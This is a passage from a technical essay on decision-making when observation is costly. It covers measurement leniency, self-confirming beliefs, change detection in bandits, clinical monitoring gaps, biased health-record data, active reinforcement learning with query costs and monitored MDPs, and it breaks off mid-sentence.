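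Measuring is best when $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.8. An agent that knows only that $p$ is between 0.5 and 0.9 plans for 0.9, so it takes the safe action without measuring. If $p$ is 0.5, it has given up a return of 0.3.

Pessimism can also make a look more valuable. In another of Krale and colleagues' examples, two states need different actions, and the right action earns 0.8 in the first state and 1 in the second. If the agent measures, the worst case is that the first state always occurs, which leaves 0.8. If the agent does not measure, the worst case is that the first state occurs with probability 0.56, which leaves an average of 0.44 whichever action the agent takes. Measuring is therefore worthwhile at any cost up to 0.36. Whether pessimism discourages looking depends on whether the worst case is predictable.

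Krale and colleagues let the cautious agent take extra measurements, a remedy they call *measurement leniency*. The agent keeps two beliefs, one from the worst-case model and one from a milder model, and measures if the measuring value is zero or more under either model. The calculation with the milder model must account for the agent still acting cautiously afterwards. If the agent would take the safe action in both states, knowing which state it is in doesn't help it, even if a bolder agent would benefit from knowing.

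Leniency only adds measurements, so it loses at most the cost of measuring at every step, which is also the limit for act-then-measure. The limit is lower the fewer steps the cautious and lenient agents disagree on.

Krale and colleagues tested the idea in a winding maze. A safe action moves the agent one or two squares with equal probability, while a risky one moves it three squares with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves it in place. The risky action moves the agent farther on average, 1.8 squares against 1.5. But if each probability could be up to 1.67 times its stated value, the risky action's worst-case average would be 1.0, against 1.17 for the safe one. Agents that planned for this much uncertainty then ran in mazes with different amounts of it. Those with leniency based on the average or optimistic model did slightly worse when the uncertainty was large, but better when it was small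 because their extra measurements let them take advantage of the more favourable conditions.

In a larger test, a simulated drone flew along a windy corridor with 39,204 possible states, and leniency made no significant difference. Krale and colleagues suspect that the worst case in the corridor already gave the pessimistic agent enough reason to measure. They leave open whether leniency matters in realistic settings. Leniency can help only where pessimism has suppressed useful measurements, and the danger of hitting a wall makes a pessimistic agent measure more.

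### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

An agent with a wrong model may also avoid the observations that would correct it. Suppose the engineer believes that the pump's hazard rate is 0.00001 per minute when it is really 0.001. By the square-root rule, the gap between inspections grows from 32 minutes to 316. The true average cost rises from 0.063 per minute to 0.289, about 4.6 times as much. (The rule's own approximation gives five times, because it ignores the fact that a pump that has already failed cannot fail again.)

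The engineer can correct this mistake because they still inspect the pump. At the true hazard rate, they will find a failed pump in 27 per cent of inspections, but they expect to find one in about 0.3 per cent. The first failure should turn up after about four inspections on average, or 20 hours. If the engineer revises the estimate after such failures, they will soon inspect more often.

An agent that never looks has no such protection. In the hidden switch example, suppose the discount factor is 0.95 and the agent gets no feedback on its guesses. If the agent believes that the switch flips with probability 0.2 per step, it values a look at 1.16 at most, so it never looks when the cost is 1.5. If the true probability is 0.01, a look is worth up to 7.2. The agent could discover this by looking twice in quick succession, but it doesn't look at all because it expects a look to be worth less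 than its cost.

Game theorists call this kind of trap a *self-confirming equilibrium*. Each player chooses the best action given beliefs that agree with everything the player observes but may be wrong about what would happen if the player acted differently. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, traces the idea to Battigalli in 1987 and to Fudenberg and Levine in 1993. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) cites older work on single decision-makers, starting with Rothschild in 1974, which found that it can be optimal to end up with incorrect beliefs when experiments are costly. An agent may therefore act reasonably given its beliefs at every step and still fall short when judged against a correct model.

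Formenti studies players who suspect that all their models may be wrong. More informative feedback shrinks the set of outcomes that wrong beliefs can sustain, but greater aversion to uncertainty does not do so consistently. This may be because a cautious agent can respond to its doubts by avoiding the uncertain option instead of investigating it, as the lucky and unlucky states suggest.

Psychologists call a common case the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one. As *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* explains, a very poor result leads people to abandon an option, so they get no further experience that would reveal its true value. The error is one-sided because people keep trying an option they overrate and soon find out it is worse than they thought.

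Reinforcement learning can produce the same effect without a built-in dislike of risk. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* varied how much weight a standard learning model gives to recent results and how strongly it favours the option that currently seems best. The model became too averse to risk when either was high. Heavy weight on recent results lets one bad result dominate the model's estimate of an option, and strongly favouring the option that seems best prevents the further trials that would correct that estimate.

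Success can also preserve a wrong belief. *The road not taken* describes an experiment by Harris and colleagues in which people chose repeatedly between two identical options after an early phase that made one look better. When 25 per cent of choices were rewarded, people sampled both options fairly evenly and lost their bias towards the one that had looked better. When 75 per cent were rewarded, they tended to settle early on the option they favoured and kept the bias throughout. An agent that gets satisfactory results may therefore be less likely to discover that it could do better.

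AI agents that keep written notes can record such beliefs explicitly. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), one agent's notes included the false claim that it could not build towers reliably by placing blocks and should throw them instead. The agent built significantly taller towers after the experimenters erased this claim. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) describes an agent that tried to fuse two gems, jade and opal, and got slag. An automatic process used the agent's experience to write its instructions for a later episode. These instructions prohibited all fusion in two tiers, including combinations the agent had not tested. Its score levelled off at 83. One case cannot show that the rule held the score down, but while the agent followed the rule, it could not test whether the prohibited fusions would raise its score.

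### When the world changes

Even a correct belief can keep an agent from noticing that the world has since changed. Researchers have studied this mostly in *bandit* problems, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of that one. An efficient learner soon concentrates on the best option. If a neglected option later becomes better while the preferred one's reward stays the same, the learner sees no sign of the change.

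To guard against unseen changes, a learner must explore more than it would need to if nothing changed. *Partition Tree Weighting for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2025) cites a theorem about learners whose regret grows only logarithmically with time in an unchanging world, which is about as good as possible. Any such learner must have regret of at least the order of $t/\log t$ after $t$ steps in some changing world. That is almost proportional to time, so its average loss per step hardly falls.

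Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, make this exploration deliberate. Their method, DAL, adds two parts to an ordinary bandit learner:

1. At regular intervals, the learner must try each of a small set of options, whatever it currently believes about them.
2. A detector divides the record of each option's rewards at every possible point and compares the averages before and after. If a difference is too large to be plausible as chance, the learner discards what it has learned and starts again.

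The set of options has to be small enough to limit exploration, yet varied enough that any important change alters the reward of at least one of them. DAL outperformed the best existing methods in tests on nine kinds of bandit problem. Its guarantee covers only changes that are large enough to detect and far enough apart for the learner to collect evidence between them.

*A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) lengthens the gaps between bouts of exploration until the detector finds a change, then restarts the schedule. As with the pump, frequent checks cost more and infrequent ones delay detection. *DARLING* (2026) extends forced probing from bandits to full reinforcement learning. At set intervals, its agent spends an episode choosing actions at random, and detectors monitor both rewards and state transitions.

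The oldest remedy of this kind is Dyna-Q+, which Richard Sutton introduced in the early 1990s. According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), it gives each action a bonus proportional to the square root of the time since the agent last tried it in that state. A neglected action therefore becomes more attractive until the agent tries it again.

The bonus can reduce performance before a change without improving it afterward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reran a standard test in which the open route through a maze closes and another opens. Before the change, Dyna-Q+ reached the goal 37.4 times on average, compared with 42.2 for the same algorithm without the bonus. After the change, the averages were 9.6 and 9.8. Sutton and Barto's textbook reports a faster recovery with the bonus, so the benefit seems to depend on the details of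 the test.

These learners at least see the results of the actions they take. An agent with costly observations may see nothing, so even its usual course of action can go wrong unnoticed. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi et al., 2023) analyses a related problem, in which a learner sorts items into two classes but finds out whether it was right only when it picks one particular class. For example, an inspector may have to taste an apple to learn whether it is bad. If some rule in the learner's repertoire is always right, the number of mistakes over $T$ items with full feedback either stays below a fixed limit or grows in proportion to $T$. With apple-tasting feedback, it can also grow as $\sqrt{T}$. For some problems, then, the number of mistakes would stay below a fixed limit with full feedback but keeps growing with restricted feedback, though ever more slowly.

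### Losses missing from the reward

An agent with a perfect model will still look too rarely if its reward leaves out some of the harm that a look could prevent. Suppose the pump's owner loses 2 per minute when it fails, but the failure also floods a neighbour's land, and the true loss is 50 per minute. The best gap is then

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 1}{0.001 \times 50}} = \sqrt{40} \approx 6 \text{ minutes}.$$

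An agent that counts only the owner's loss inspects every 32 minutes. Its reward shows an average cost of 0.063 per minute, while the true cost is about 0.82, or 13 times as much. Inspecting every six minutes would reduce the true cost to 0.32.

More data cannot correct this error, because the failures already occur exactly as often as the agent predicts. An engineer with the wrong hazard rate, by contrast, finds more failed pumps than expected. Further training only brings the agent closer to the 32-minute gap, which is the best answer to the problem its designer set, so someone who knows about the neighbour has to make the correction.

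A loss can also be present in the reward but count for too little. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a loss of 50 that appears 50 steps after the failure counts as 3.8. If it appears after the training episode ends, it does not count at all.

The direct remedy is to add the missing loss to the reward. A designer who cannot do this could lower the agent's inspection cost instead. The best gap depends on the ratio of $c$ to $L$, so dividing the inspection cost by 25 also brings the gap down to six minutes. But this corrects only the timing of inspections. If the agent can also choose to run the pump at a higher pressure that makes failures more likely, it will still give too little weight to the neighbour's loss. A reward that omits a harm can also make an agent look too often, as would happen if the health app ignored the harm its surveys do.

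The designer needs only a rough estimate of the loss. If the loss is between 2 and 50 per minute, inspecting every 14 minutes costs at most 34 per cent more than the best schedule for the true loss. Fourteen minutes is the best interval for a loss of 10 per minute, which is five times the lower limit and a fifth of the upper one.

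## What goes unnoticed between observations?

The engineer who inspects the pump every 32 minutes, the best gap for the costs given earlier, knows its condition only at those moments. The time between inspections is a *blind spot*, in which events go unrecorded. What the engineer finds at the next inspection depends on whether an event lasts, clears by itself, does irreversible damage, or builds up slowly.

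### Failures that last

If the pump fails and stays failed, the next inspection detects the failure after 16 minutes on average (half the gap between inspections) and 32 minutes at most. At a loss of 2 per minute, the total loss is 32 on average and 64 at most. The schedule already reflects these losses.

Anaesthetists face the same delay when they measure blood pressure with an arm cuff instead of a continuous monitor. *The Effect of Intermittent versus Continuous Non-Invasive Blood Pressure Monitoring* compared the two in 268 patients during surgery. The cuff detected 92 per cent of episodes of low blood pressure, a median of 1.2 minutes after the continuous monitor did. That delay is about what the pump calculation predicts for readings two or three minutes apart. But 72 patients had at least one episode that the cuff missed, presumably because it ended before the next reading.

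The 16-minute average is correct only if one inspection is enough to recognise a failure. With a noisy gauge, a single low reading may be due to chance, so the engineer has to balance late detection against false alarms. Statisticians call this problem *quickest change detection*, and *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* (2011) adds a cost for each reading. Its method keeps a running probability that a change has happened, skips readings while that probability is low, and declares a change once it is high enough. According to the survey *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), this can cut the observation cost by more than half, with a delay within 10 per cent of that of the standard method, which takes every reading. That result holds for normally distributed readings and a moderate limit on false alarms.

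### Faults that clear before the next look

Now suppose that a valve sticks for five minutes and then frees itself. If this happens at a random moment, an inspection falls within the five minutes with probability 5/32, or about 16 per cent. More generally, if a fault lasts $d$ minutes and the gap is $T$ minutes, the chance of seeing it is

$$P(\text{seen}) = \min\left(\frac{d}{T},\, 1\right).$$

Missing most of these faults can be the right choice. An inspection that catches a fault finds it halfway through on average, so an immediate repair saves 2.5 minutes, worth 5. Since an inspection costs 1, at least one in five must find a fault to justify the cost. With five-minute faults, this requires a fault at least every 25 minutes on average.

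The faults the engineer sees tend to be longer than average, because long faults are easier to catch. If half of all faults last 2 minutes and half last 20, ten of every eleven the engineer sees are long ones. The faults she sees last about 18 minutes on average, compared with 11 for all faults.

Cardiologists have measured the chance of missing such events. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke and often comes and goes. *Simulation of Daily Snapshot Rhythm Monitoring to Identify Atrial Fibrillation* used patients' continuous heart records to simulate one brief reading a day. These readings would have caught 10 per cent of the patients with the condition after 14 days, 15 per cent after 28 days and up to 50 per cent after a year.

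If every patient had the same chance of detection each day, a method that detects 10 per cent of patients in two weeks would detect about 94 per cent in a year. The shortfall suggests that the chance of detection differs widely between patients. Daily readings soon detect those with frequent or long episodes but may miss the others for years.

Episodes also seem to cluster in time. The review *Detection of occult atrial fibrillation in patients with embolic stroke* describes a study by Ziegler and colleagues of 574 patients with known atrial fibrillation whose implanted devices monitored their hearts continuously. Among the patients whose devices recorded episodes, the researchers calculated the share that occasional monitoring would have identified.

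| Monitoring schedule | Share of patients identified |
|---|---|
| One day a year | 31.3% |
| Seven days in a row | 48.9% |
| One day every quarter | 54.2% |
| Thirty days in a row | 64.6% |
| One day every month | 71.0% |

Monitoring on four separate days detected more patients with episodes than monitoring on seven consecutive days, and twelve separate days detected more than thirty consecutive days. A negative result was weak evidence that a patient had no episodes. Of the cases in which one day of monitoring a year found nothing, only 21.5 per cent had no episodes in the continuous record.

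Nurses on hospital wards typically check vital signs every four to six hours. *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring*, a randomised trial, cites two studies at the Cleveland Clinic that ran continuous monitors alongside these checks. Sun and colleagues found that a fifth of patients had low blood oxygen for at least ten minutes in every hour, and that nurses missed 90 per cent of the episodes. Turan and colleagues found that about a fifth had low blood pressure for at least 15 minutes at a stretch, and that the checks missed about half of the episodes.

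Checks every four hours would catch only 6 per cent of 15-minute episodes if the timing of the two were unrelated. The checks caught about half, so many episodes must have lasted much longer, or nurses must have checked more often when a patient looked unwell. The *PeriOperative Quality Initiative (POQI) international consensus statement on perioperative arterial pressure management* says that four-hourly checks nearly always miss low blood pressure and low oxygen on wards. Turan and colleagues' figure for blood pressure is less extreme.

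### Damage that nobody can undo

An inspection can also reveal a failure too late to help. Suppose the pump's motor burns out if nobody repairs a failure within ten minutes. With inspections every 32 minutes, the engineer still finds every failure, after 16 minutes on average, but saves the motor in only 10/32 of cases, or 31 per cent. Inspecting every ten minutes would save it every time. With the earlier costs, the ten-minute schedule is better than the 32-minute one if a new motor costs more than about 68.

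If the damage is immediate, no later inspection can prevent it, so the agent has to observe the state before it acts. In an ACNO-MDP, this means the agent must already have measured the state on the previous step.

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) derives the least sensing that a robot needs before an irreversible action if it may rely only on what it knows. The paper calls this the price of safety. In 17 of 19 cases, the robot's planner used exactly this minimum, a single sensor reading of 5.7 seconds. The other two cases were handovers in which the robot also had to check what it was holding. Each took more than 150 seconds, compared with a theoretical minimum of 64.7 seconds. The two rules that the paper compares for when to sense led to the same amount of sensing before irreversible actions. They differed only before reversible ones, where a wrong assumption loses time but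 no hardware.

Control engineers study the related problem of keeping a system within a set of safe states, such as positions clear of an obstacle. Some definitions of safety require the system to be in this set only when the controller takes a sample. *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (2022) uses such a definition, on the grounds that violations between samples can be inconsequential at high sampling rates and may not be detectable. This is reasonable for a car that moves at 10 metres per second and takes 100 samples per second, since it travels only 10 centimetres between samples. If it took one sample every ten seconds, it would travel 100 metres between samples and could hit something on the way while still meeting the definition.

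The alternative is to guarantee safety throughout the gap between samples, which requires a margin for whatever might happen in that time. If the margin is too large, the controller may have no acceptable action. In *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) found less cautious conditions that still guarantee safety when a controller holds its action fixed between samples. In simulations of a vehicle avoiding obstacles and a spacecraft turning, their methods completed tasks on which earlier methods failed.

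For satellites, the gaps can be long. Many cannot measure their own position and rely on ground stations, which have limited capacity. Breeden, Zaccarian and Panagou (2024), in *Robust Safety-Critical Control for Systems with Sporadic Measurements and Dwell Time Constraints*, calculate how wrong the satellite's estimate could become in the meantime. Let $\rho_r$ and $\rho_v$ be the largest possible errors in position and velocity. Between measurements they grow as

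$$\dot\rho_r = \rho_v, \qquad \dot\rho_v = \ell_r \rho_r + \ell_v \rho_v + w,$$

where $w$ is the largest disturbance that the model leaves out, and $\ell_r$ and $\ell_v$ limit how much an error in position or velocity can distort the predicted acceleration. The controller treats every state within these errors as possible and keeps them all safe until its next chance to act.

Without the two $\ell$ terms, the position error after time $t$ is

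$$\rho_r(t) = \rho_r(0) + \rho_v(0)\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}wt^2.$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that a measurement leaves errors of 10 metres in position and 1 centimetre per second in velocity, and that $w$ is 0.00001 metres per second squared. The possible position error grows to about 111 metres after one hour and 341 metres after two. Unlike uncertainty about the hidden switch, this error does not level off. The guarantee also depends on disturbances staying within $w$, and a larger one may go undetected until the next measurement.

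### Drift that looks normal

Slow drift is visible at every inspection, but the engineer may not recognise it. Suppose the pump's flow falls by 0.05 per cent of its original value each minute, and the engineer raises an alarm if it has dropped by more than 5 per cent since the last inspection. The flow drops by only 1.6 per cent in each 32-minute gap, so the engineer never raises the alarm. After 20 inspections, or less than 11 hours, the pump has lost 32 per cent of its flow.

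Inspecting more often makes this worse, because it shrinks the change from one inspection to the next. Inspections more than 100 minutes apart would set off the alarm. Comparing each reading with the original flow is a better remedy, and it reveals the problem at the fourth inspection.

A learning agent fails to notice drift if it keeps re-estimating its model from recent observations, because the model shifts with the drift and each new level becomes the baseline. Quickest change detection does not directly solve this problem, because its standard form assumes that the process changes at a single moment.

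### Whether a missed event teaches the agent anything

A fault that clears between inspections leaves no trace in the observed states, but it still reduces the reward. What the agent can learn from the fault depends on when, or whether, the agent sees that reward. Researchers have adopted four conventions for this.

In Krale and colleagues' model, as in most earlier work, the agent receives the reward at every step. Bellinger and colleagues withhold the reward on steps without a measurement, and Ryabchenko and Mou reveal only the total reward at the next observation.

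The fourth convention is the *monitored MDP*, which *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) uses to study hidden rewards. The environment always produces a reward, but a separate process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees it. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who scores the agent's work and then leaves. The task has not changed, and the supervisor would still give the same scores if present.

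The table applies each convention to two cases. The first is a five-minute fault that no inspection catches, with a true loss of 10. The second is a lasting failure that an inspection finds after 16 minutes, with a true loss of 32.

| Convention | What the agent sees of the missed fault | What it sees of the lasting failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reward arrives at every step | A loss of 2 in each of five minutes | A loss of 2 in each of 16 minutes |
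| Reward withheld without a look | Nothing | The failed pump and a loss of 2 for the minute of the inspection |
| Total revealed at the next look | A loss of 10 at an unknown time | The failed pump and a loss of 32 |
| Reward hidden by a monitor | Nothing, unless the monitor reveals it | The failed pump, but no loss unless the monitor reveals it |

When rewards arrive at every step, they give the agent rough information about the pump without a measurement, and it could inspect the pump as soon as they fall. Existing algorithms do not necessarily use rewards this way. After a skipped measurement, Dyna-ATMQ predicts the state from its transition model alone. AMRL-Q uses the reward to update its value estimates but changes its transition probabilities only after a measurement. Its value estimate for running the pump could therefore fall while its transition model still assigns zero probability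 to the pump failing.

An agent that sees only the total reward for the gap between two observations can tell that something went wrong but not what. A loss of 10 could come from a fault that lasted five minutes at 2 per minute or ten minutes at 1 per minute. Over many gaps, the agent can still learn the average reward of a given sequence of actions, which is all it needs to choose between sequences.

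During a gap between observations, a withheld reward and a hidden one look the same to the agent, but they give it different goals. In Bellinger and colleagues' method, a bonus for not looking replaces the withheld reward, so an agent running the pump would lose no reward from a fault between inspections. In a monitored MDP, the hidden loss still counts in full, so the agent has a reason to prevent it but may be unable to learn how.

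### Why the gaps are not random

The pump calculations assumed that faults are unrelated to the timing of inspections. But an agent looks least often when its model predicts that looking would not change its next action, so its records underrepresent the events that its model gets wrong.

Suppose two identical pumps each have a five-minute fault once every 1,000 minutes on average. An engineer trusts pump A and inspects it every 316 minutes, but inspects pump B every 32 minutes. Over 100,000 minutes, each pump has about 100 faults, but the engineer records about 16 at pump B and one or two at pump A. This difference seems to justify trusting pump A.

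Dividing the number of faults found by the number of inspections removes this bias, since each pump is faulty at about 0.5 per cent of its inspections. But the estimate for pump A is based on a tenth as many inspections, and there is about a one in five chance that none of them finds a fault.

This correction works only if everything that influenced the timing is in the record. In an ACNO-MDP, the agent can use only its past observations, actions and rewards to decide when to look, so someone with the full log can account for the timing. But if the engineer also makes extra visits after hearing an odd noise and doesn't write down the noise, the share of inspections that find a fault will overstate how often the pump is faulty.

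Doctors often order tests because they suspect a patient is ill. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) examined the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each of 272 laboratory tests, they checked whether having the test ordered, whatever its result, was associated with surviving three years. After adjustment for age, sex and race, it was for 233 tests, or 86 per cent. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. Patients were less likely to die if they had one of the other 22, which included tests that doctors typically order at routine check-ups.

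Agniel and colleagues then compared how accurately each test's result and its timing predicted survival. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same kind. Timing was the more accurate predictor for 118 of 174 tests (68 per cent).

The time of a white blood cell test can indicate how sick a patient is, even when the result is normal. Among patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4 per cent survived, compared with 93.0 per cent of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4 per cent of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. The hour itself does not affect health, but doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Whether the patient was staying in hospital explained only part of the association between test time and survival.

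Records therefore contain much more about sick patients than healthy ones. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia (*Hidden in plain sight*, 2014). Those in the fourth class of a standard illness scale had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as those in the first and healthiest class. A researcher who selects only patients with plenty of data will select too many sick ones.

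The absence of a test also carries information. In *Missingness as Stability*, Fleming, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2019) studied 8,983 intensive-care patients on heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Doctors monitor heparin's effect with a test that measures how many seconds the blood takes to clot. For each order of this test, the researchers compared the clotting times just before and just after it, and checked whether the change depended on which other tests the doctors had ordered at the same time.

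For six of the other tests, clotting times changed significantly less when the test was missing. The median change was 27.10 seconds without a prothrombin test, another measure of clotting, and 35.44 seconds with one. Three of the six were liver tests, and liver damage can disrupt clotting. The doctors had probably ordered fewer tests for patients they considered stable, and on average they were right. But the patients without the extra test were only relatively stable, since their clotting times often moved across much of the target range, which is only 40 seconds wide.

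Fleming and colleagues warn that researchers who prepare such records for reinforcement learning often fill each gap with the last observed value without marking the filled-in values. In the pump example, this would record a failed pump as working until the next inspection. When Fleming and colleagues added a marker for missing values, the estimated return of the learned treatment policy improved under all four estimation methods, but not by a statistically significant amount.

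The hospital records show that the gaps between doctors' observations are informative, but they don't show what happened during those gaps. To find out, researchers need to compare occasional observations with a continuous record, as in the ward and heart-rhythm studies. Whether occasional monitoring underestimates or overestimates a problem also depends on what prompts each observation. The review *Atrial Fibrillation Burden* explains that intermittent monitoring may miss short or symptomless episodes, while a recording from an active period can make the disease look more severe than it is in the long run.

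### Another meaning of "blind spot"

Some researchers use "blind spot" for errors that more frequent observation would not reveal. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) define blind spots as regions of the state space where an agent makes unexpected errors because its training environment differs from the real world. In their example, a self-driving car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles confidently keeps driving when an ambulance is nearby instead of pulling over. The car may observe the road continuously, but its representation has no feature that distinguishes an ambulance from other traffic.

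Several real states can look like the same simulator state $s$ to the agent. The state $s$ is a blind spot if the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one of them. One bad outcome therefore proves that $s$ is a blind spot, but $s$ may still be one even after many good outcomes, because the next real state that looks the same could include an ambulance that makes the action unacceptable.

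For the pump, the equivalent is a bearing that overheats while the pressure stays normal. An agent that reads only the pressure gauge would miss the problem even if it checked every second. It needs a thermometer, or advice from someone who can tell that the bearing is hot.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues take the second approach. An expert demonstrates the task or corrects the agent's actions, and a classifier learns which states are likely to be blind spots, so the agent can ask for help there. In two simple games, the classifier predicted blind spots better than the baseline methods. The classifier relies on blind spots correlating with something the agent can already observe, such as a vehicle's size or colour.

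## What if the agent must pay to learn how well it is doing?

An agent can see the state of the world and still not know how well it is doing. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes a medical trial of two cheap treatments. Doctors charge £5,000 per patient to assess whether a treatment worked, and after 200 patients the two look almost equally good. At some point another result is not worth £5,000, but an ordinary bandit algorithm cannot take this into account because it treats results as free.

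Krueger, Evans and colleagues study the general form of this problem in *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020, first presented at a workshop in 2016). At each step, the agent chooses an action and decides whether to pay a *query cost* $c$ to see its reward. The reward counts either way, just as a patient's recovery matters even if no doctor records it. The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of $r_t - c\,q_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $q_t$ is 1 if the agent queries and 0 otherwise.

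For simplicity, the model assumes that the answer arrives at once and that the agent can ask only about its current action. In practice, keeping a person always ready to answer uses resources even when the agent asks nothing.

### Why a single result seems worthless

Observing a reward is useful only if it improves later choices, and one result rarely does. Suppose treatment A has worked for 52 of 100 patients and treatment B for 50 of 100. One more recovery on B would raise its success rate to 50.5 per cent, and one more failure on A would lower its rate to 51.5 per cent. A would still have the higher rate in either case, so an agent that considers the value of only one result at a time stops querying. Yet a few hundred more results might show that B is better, which could matter a great deal if thousands of patients will need treatment.

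The agent therefore has to value whole sequences of queries, and Krueger and colleagues show that the exact calculation quickly becomes impossible. With $K$ options that each succeed or fail, and $n$ rounds, the number of beliefs the agent might hold grows as $n^{2K}$. One of their tests had six options and 10,000 rounds, which gives on the order of $10^{48}$ possible beliefs.

The usual shortcuts for exploration do not help. An *optimistic* agent acts as if uncertain rewards were high, and a *Thompson sampling* agent draws one plausible model of the world at random and acts as if it were true. Both agents plan as if they knew the rewards, so neither has a reason to pay to see them. Q-learning fails too, as Schulze and Evans point out, because an action with a query is always worth less than the same action without one. AMRL-Q stopped measuring for much the same reason.

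Paying for rewards also makes learning fundamentally more expensive. Suppose the average rewards of two options differ by $\Delta$. It takes roughly $1/\Delta^2$ observations to tell them apart. In an ordinary bandit, each trial of the worse option loses only $\Delta$, so the total loss is about $1/\Delta$. With a query cost it is about $c/\Delta^2$, because a query costs the same however close the options are. The agent could instead pick an option without learning more and risk losing $\Delta n$ over $n$ rounds. The worst case is the gap at which both choices are equally bad:

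$$\frac{c}{\Delta^2} = \Delta n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta = \left(\frac{c}{n}\right)^{1/3} \quad \text{and the loss is about} \quad c^{1/3} n^{2/3}.$$

The same reasoning gives $n^{1/2}$ for an ordinary bandit. Over a million rounds with $c = 1$, the loss is about 10,000 when the agent must pay to observe and about 1,000 in the ordinary bandit.

### Rules of thumb for querying

Krueger and colleagues' main proposal for bandits is the *mind-changing cost heuristic*. It estimates how many queries in a row, $\hat m$, would be needed to bring the second-best option level with the best. It then compares their cost with $\hat L$, the loss the agent expects if it commits to its current favourite for all remaining rounds. The agent queries if

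$$c\,\hat m < \alpha \hat L,$$

where $\alpha$ is a number the designer sets. With $\alpha = 1$, an agent that expects to need 30 queries at a cost of 2 will query if committing now would lose 100, but not if it would lose 50.

In tests with query costs of 2 and 50, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but its performance depended less on the cost. It was also less sensitive to the choice of $\alpha$ than a fixed stopping time was to the choice of that time.

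In an MDP, the agent must also decide which rewards are worth querying. For example, every chess game begins from the same position, so a reward for reaching that position cannot affect which move is best. On a Y-shaped test problem where most states were similarly unavoidable, methods that separately estimated the value of querying each reward did well because they skipped queries about those states. On a simple chain of states, the same methods collected more reward but spent so much on queries that they did worse overall. When the query cost was high, an agent that never queried did remarkably well on the chain.

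Schulze and Evans tried planning by simulation. An existing planner, BAMCP, almost never queried, because its simulations made little use of what a query revealed and so counted the query's cost but little of its benefit. Their version, BAMCP++, adds a simple learner that improves as it receives simulated results. They tested both on two options that succeed 20 and 80 per cent of the time, with a query cost of 0.5. BAMCP++ came close to the best possible return when it had more than 15 trials, while BAMCP stayed closer to random choice.

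On 25 random MDPs, BAMCP++ averaged 60.2, compared with 55.7 for a rule that queries each action the first $N$ times and 48.5 for a version of the mind-changing heuristic. But on a ten-state problem that lasted 50 episodes, BAMCP++ scored 32.9, compared with 42.9 for the first-$N$ rule. Schulze and Evans attribute the lower score to the number of possible futures, which had grown far beyond what the planner could simulate.

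### When querying can stop

If the reward probabilities in a bandit never change, the best plan is to query for a while and then stop for good. Krueger and colleagues argue that an agent that declines a query knows no more at the next step and has one step fewer in which to use an answer, so a query that was not worth its cost before is still not worth it.

An agent should query a fixed reward early, because it can use the answer for longer, whereas it should put off measuring a hidden state until just before the result matters.

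Gao and colleagues draw the same contrast for reinforcement learning in general. As an agent learns to estimate the expected reward more accurately, its probability of measuring a hidden reward falls to zero. Its probability of measuring a hidden state may never fall to zero, because random transitions keep changing the state.

The difference is that the agent only needs to know the average reward for each action. Once doctors know that treatment A cures 80 per cent of patients and B cures 20 per cent, they can treat the next patient without knowing whether the last one recovered. If the same patient comes back, they do need to know, but the result is then information about the state. A HeartSteps survey provides both kinds of information, since the user's commitment is both the reward and part of the state.

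The contrast also depends on a fixed *reward function*, the rule that sets the reward for each state and action. If that rule changes at random, it is itself a hidden state. Suppose one of two treatments always works and earns 1, the other never works and earns 0, and they swap roles with probability $q$ at each step. This is the hidden switch again, except that the agent gets its answer only after it has chosen. The most an answer can be worth is therefore $\gamma(1-2q)$ times what a look at the switch was worth:

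$$\frac{0.5\,\gamma(1-2q)}{1-\gamma(1-2q)}.$$

The table gives this value for a discount factor of 0.95, and the best policy if a query costs 2.

| Chance of a swap per step | Most an answer can be worth | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | Query once, then never again |
| 0.01 | 6.7 | Query about every 30 steps |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | Never query |

The agent therefore needs to query repeatedly when rewards change slowly, but doing so can be pointless when they change fast. An agent that wrongly believes the rewards are fixed stops querying after one answer and never learns that they change. Forced exploration, which DAL uses in bandits with changing rewards, would reveal the change only if the agent also paid to see the results.

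### The monitor as a separate process

In active reinforcement learning, a query always works and always costs the same. In practice, the person who gives feedback may be out, or the sensor may be in another room. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, deal with this by giving the source of feedback a state of its own. A monitored MDP has two linked parts:

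- The *environment* is an ordinary MDP with reward $r^{\mathrm e}$.
- The *monitor* has its own state, such as whether the owner is at home, and its own actions, such as asking for feedback. It also has its own reward $r^{\mathrm m}$, which is negative if monitoring costs something.

The agent sees $r^{\mathrm m}$ and a *proxy reward* $\hat r^{\mathrm e}$, which is either a number or the empty symbol $\bot$. But its goal is to maximise

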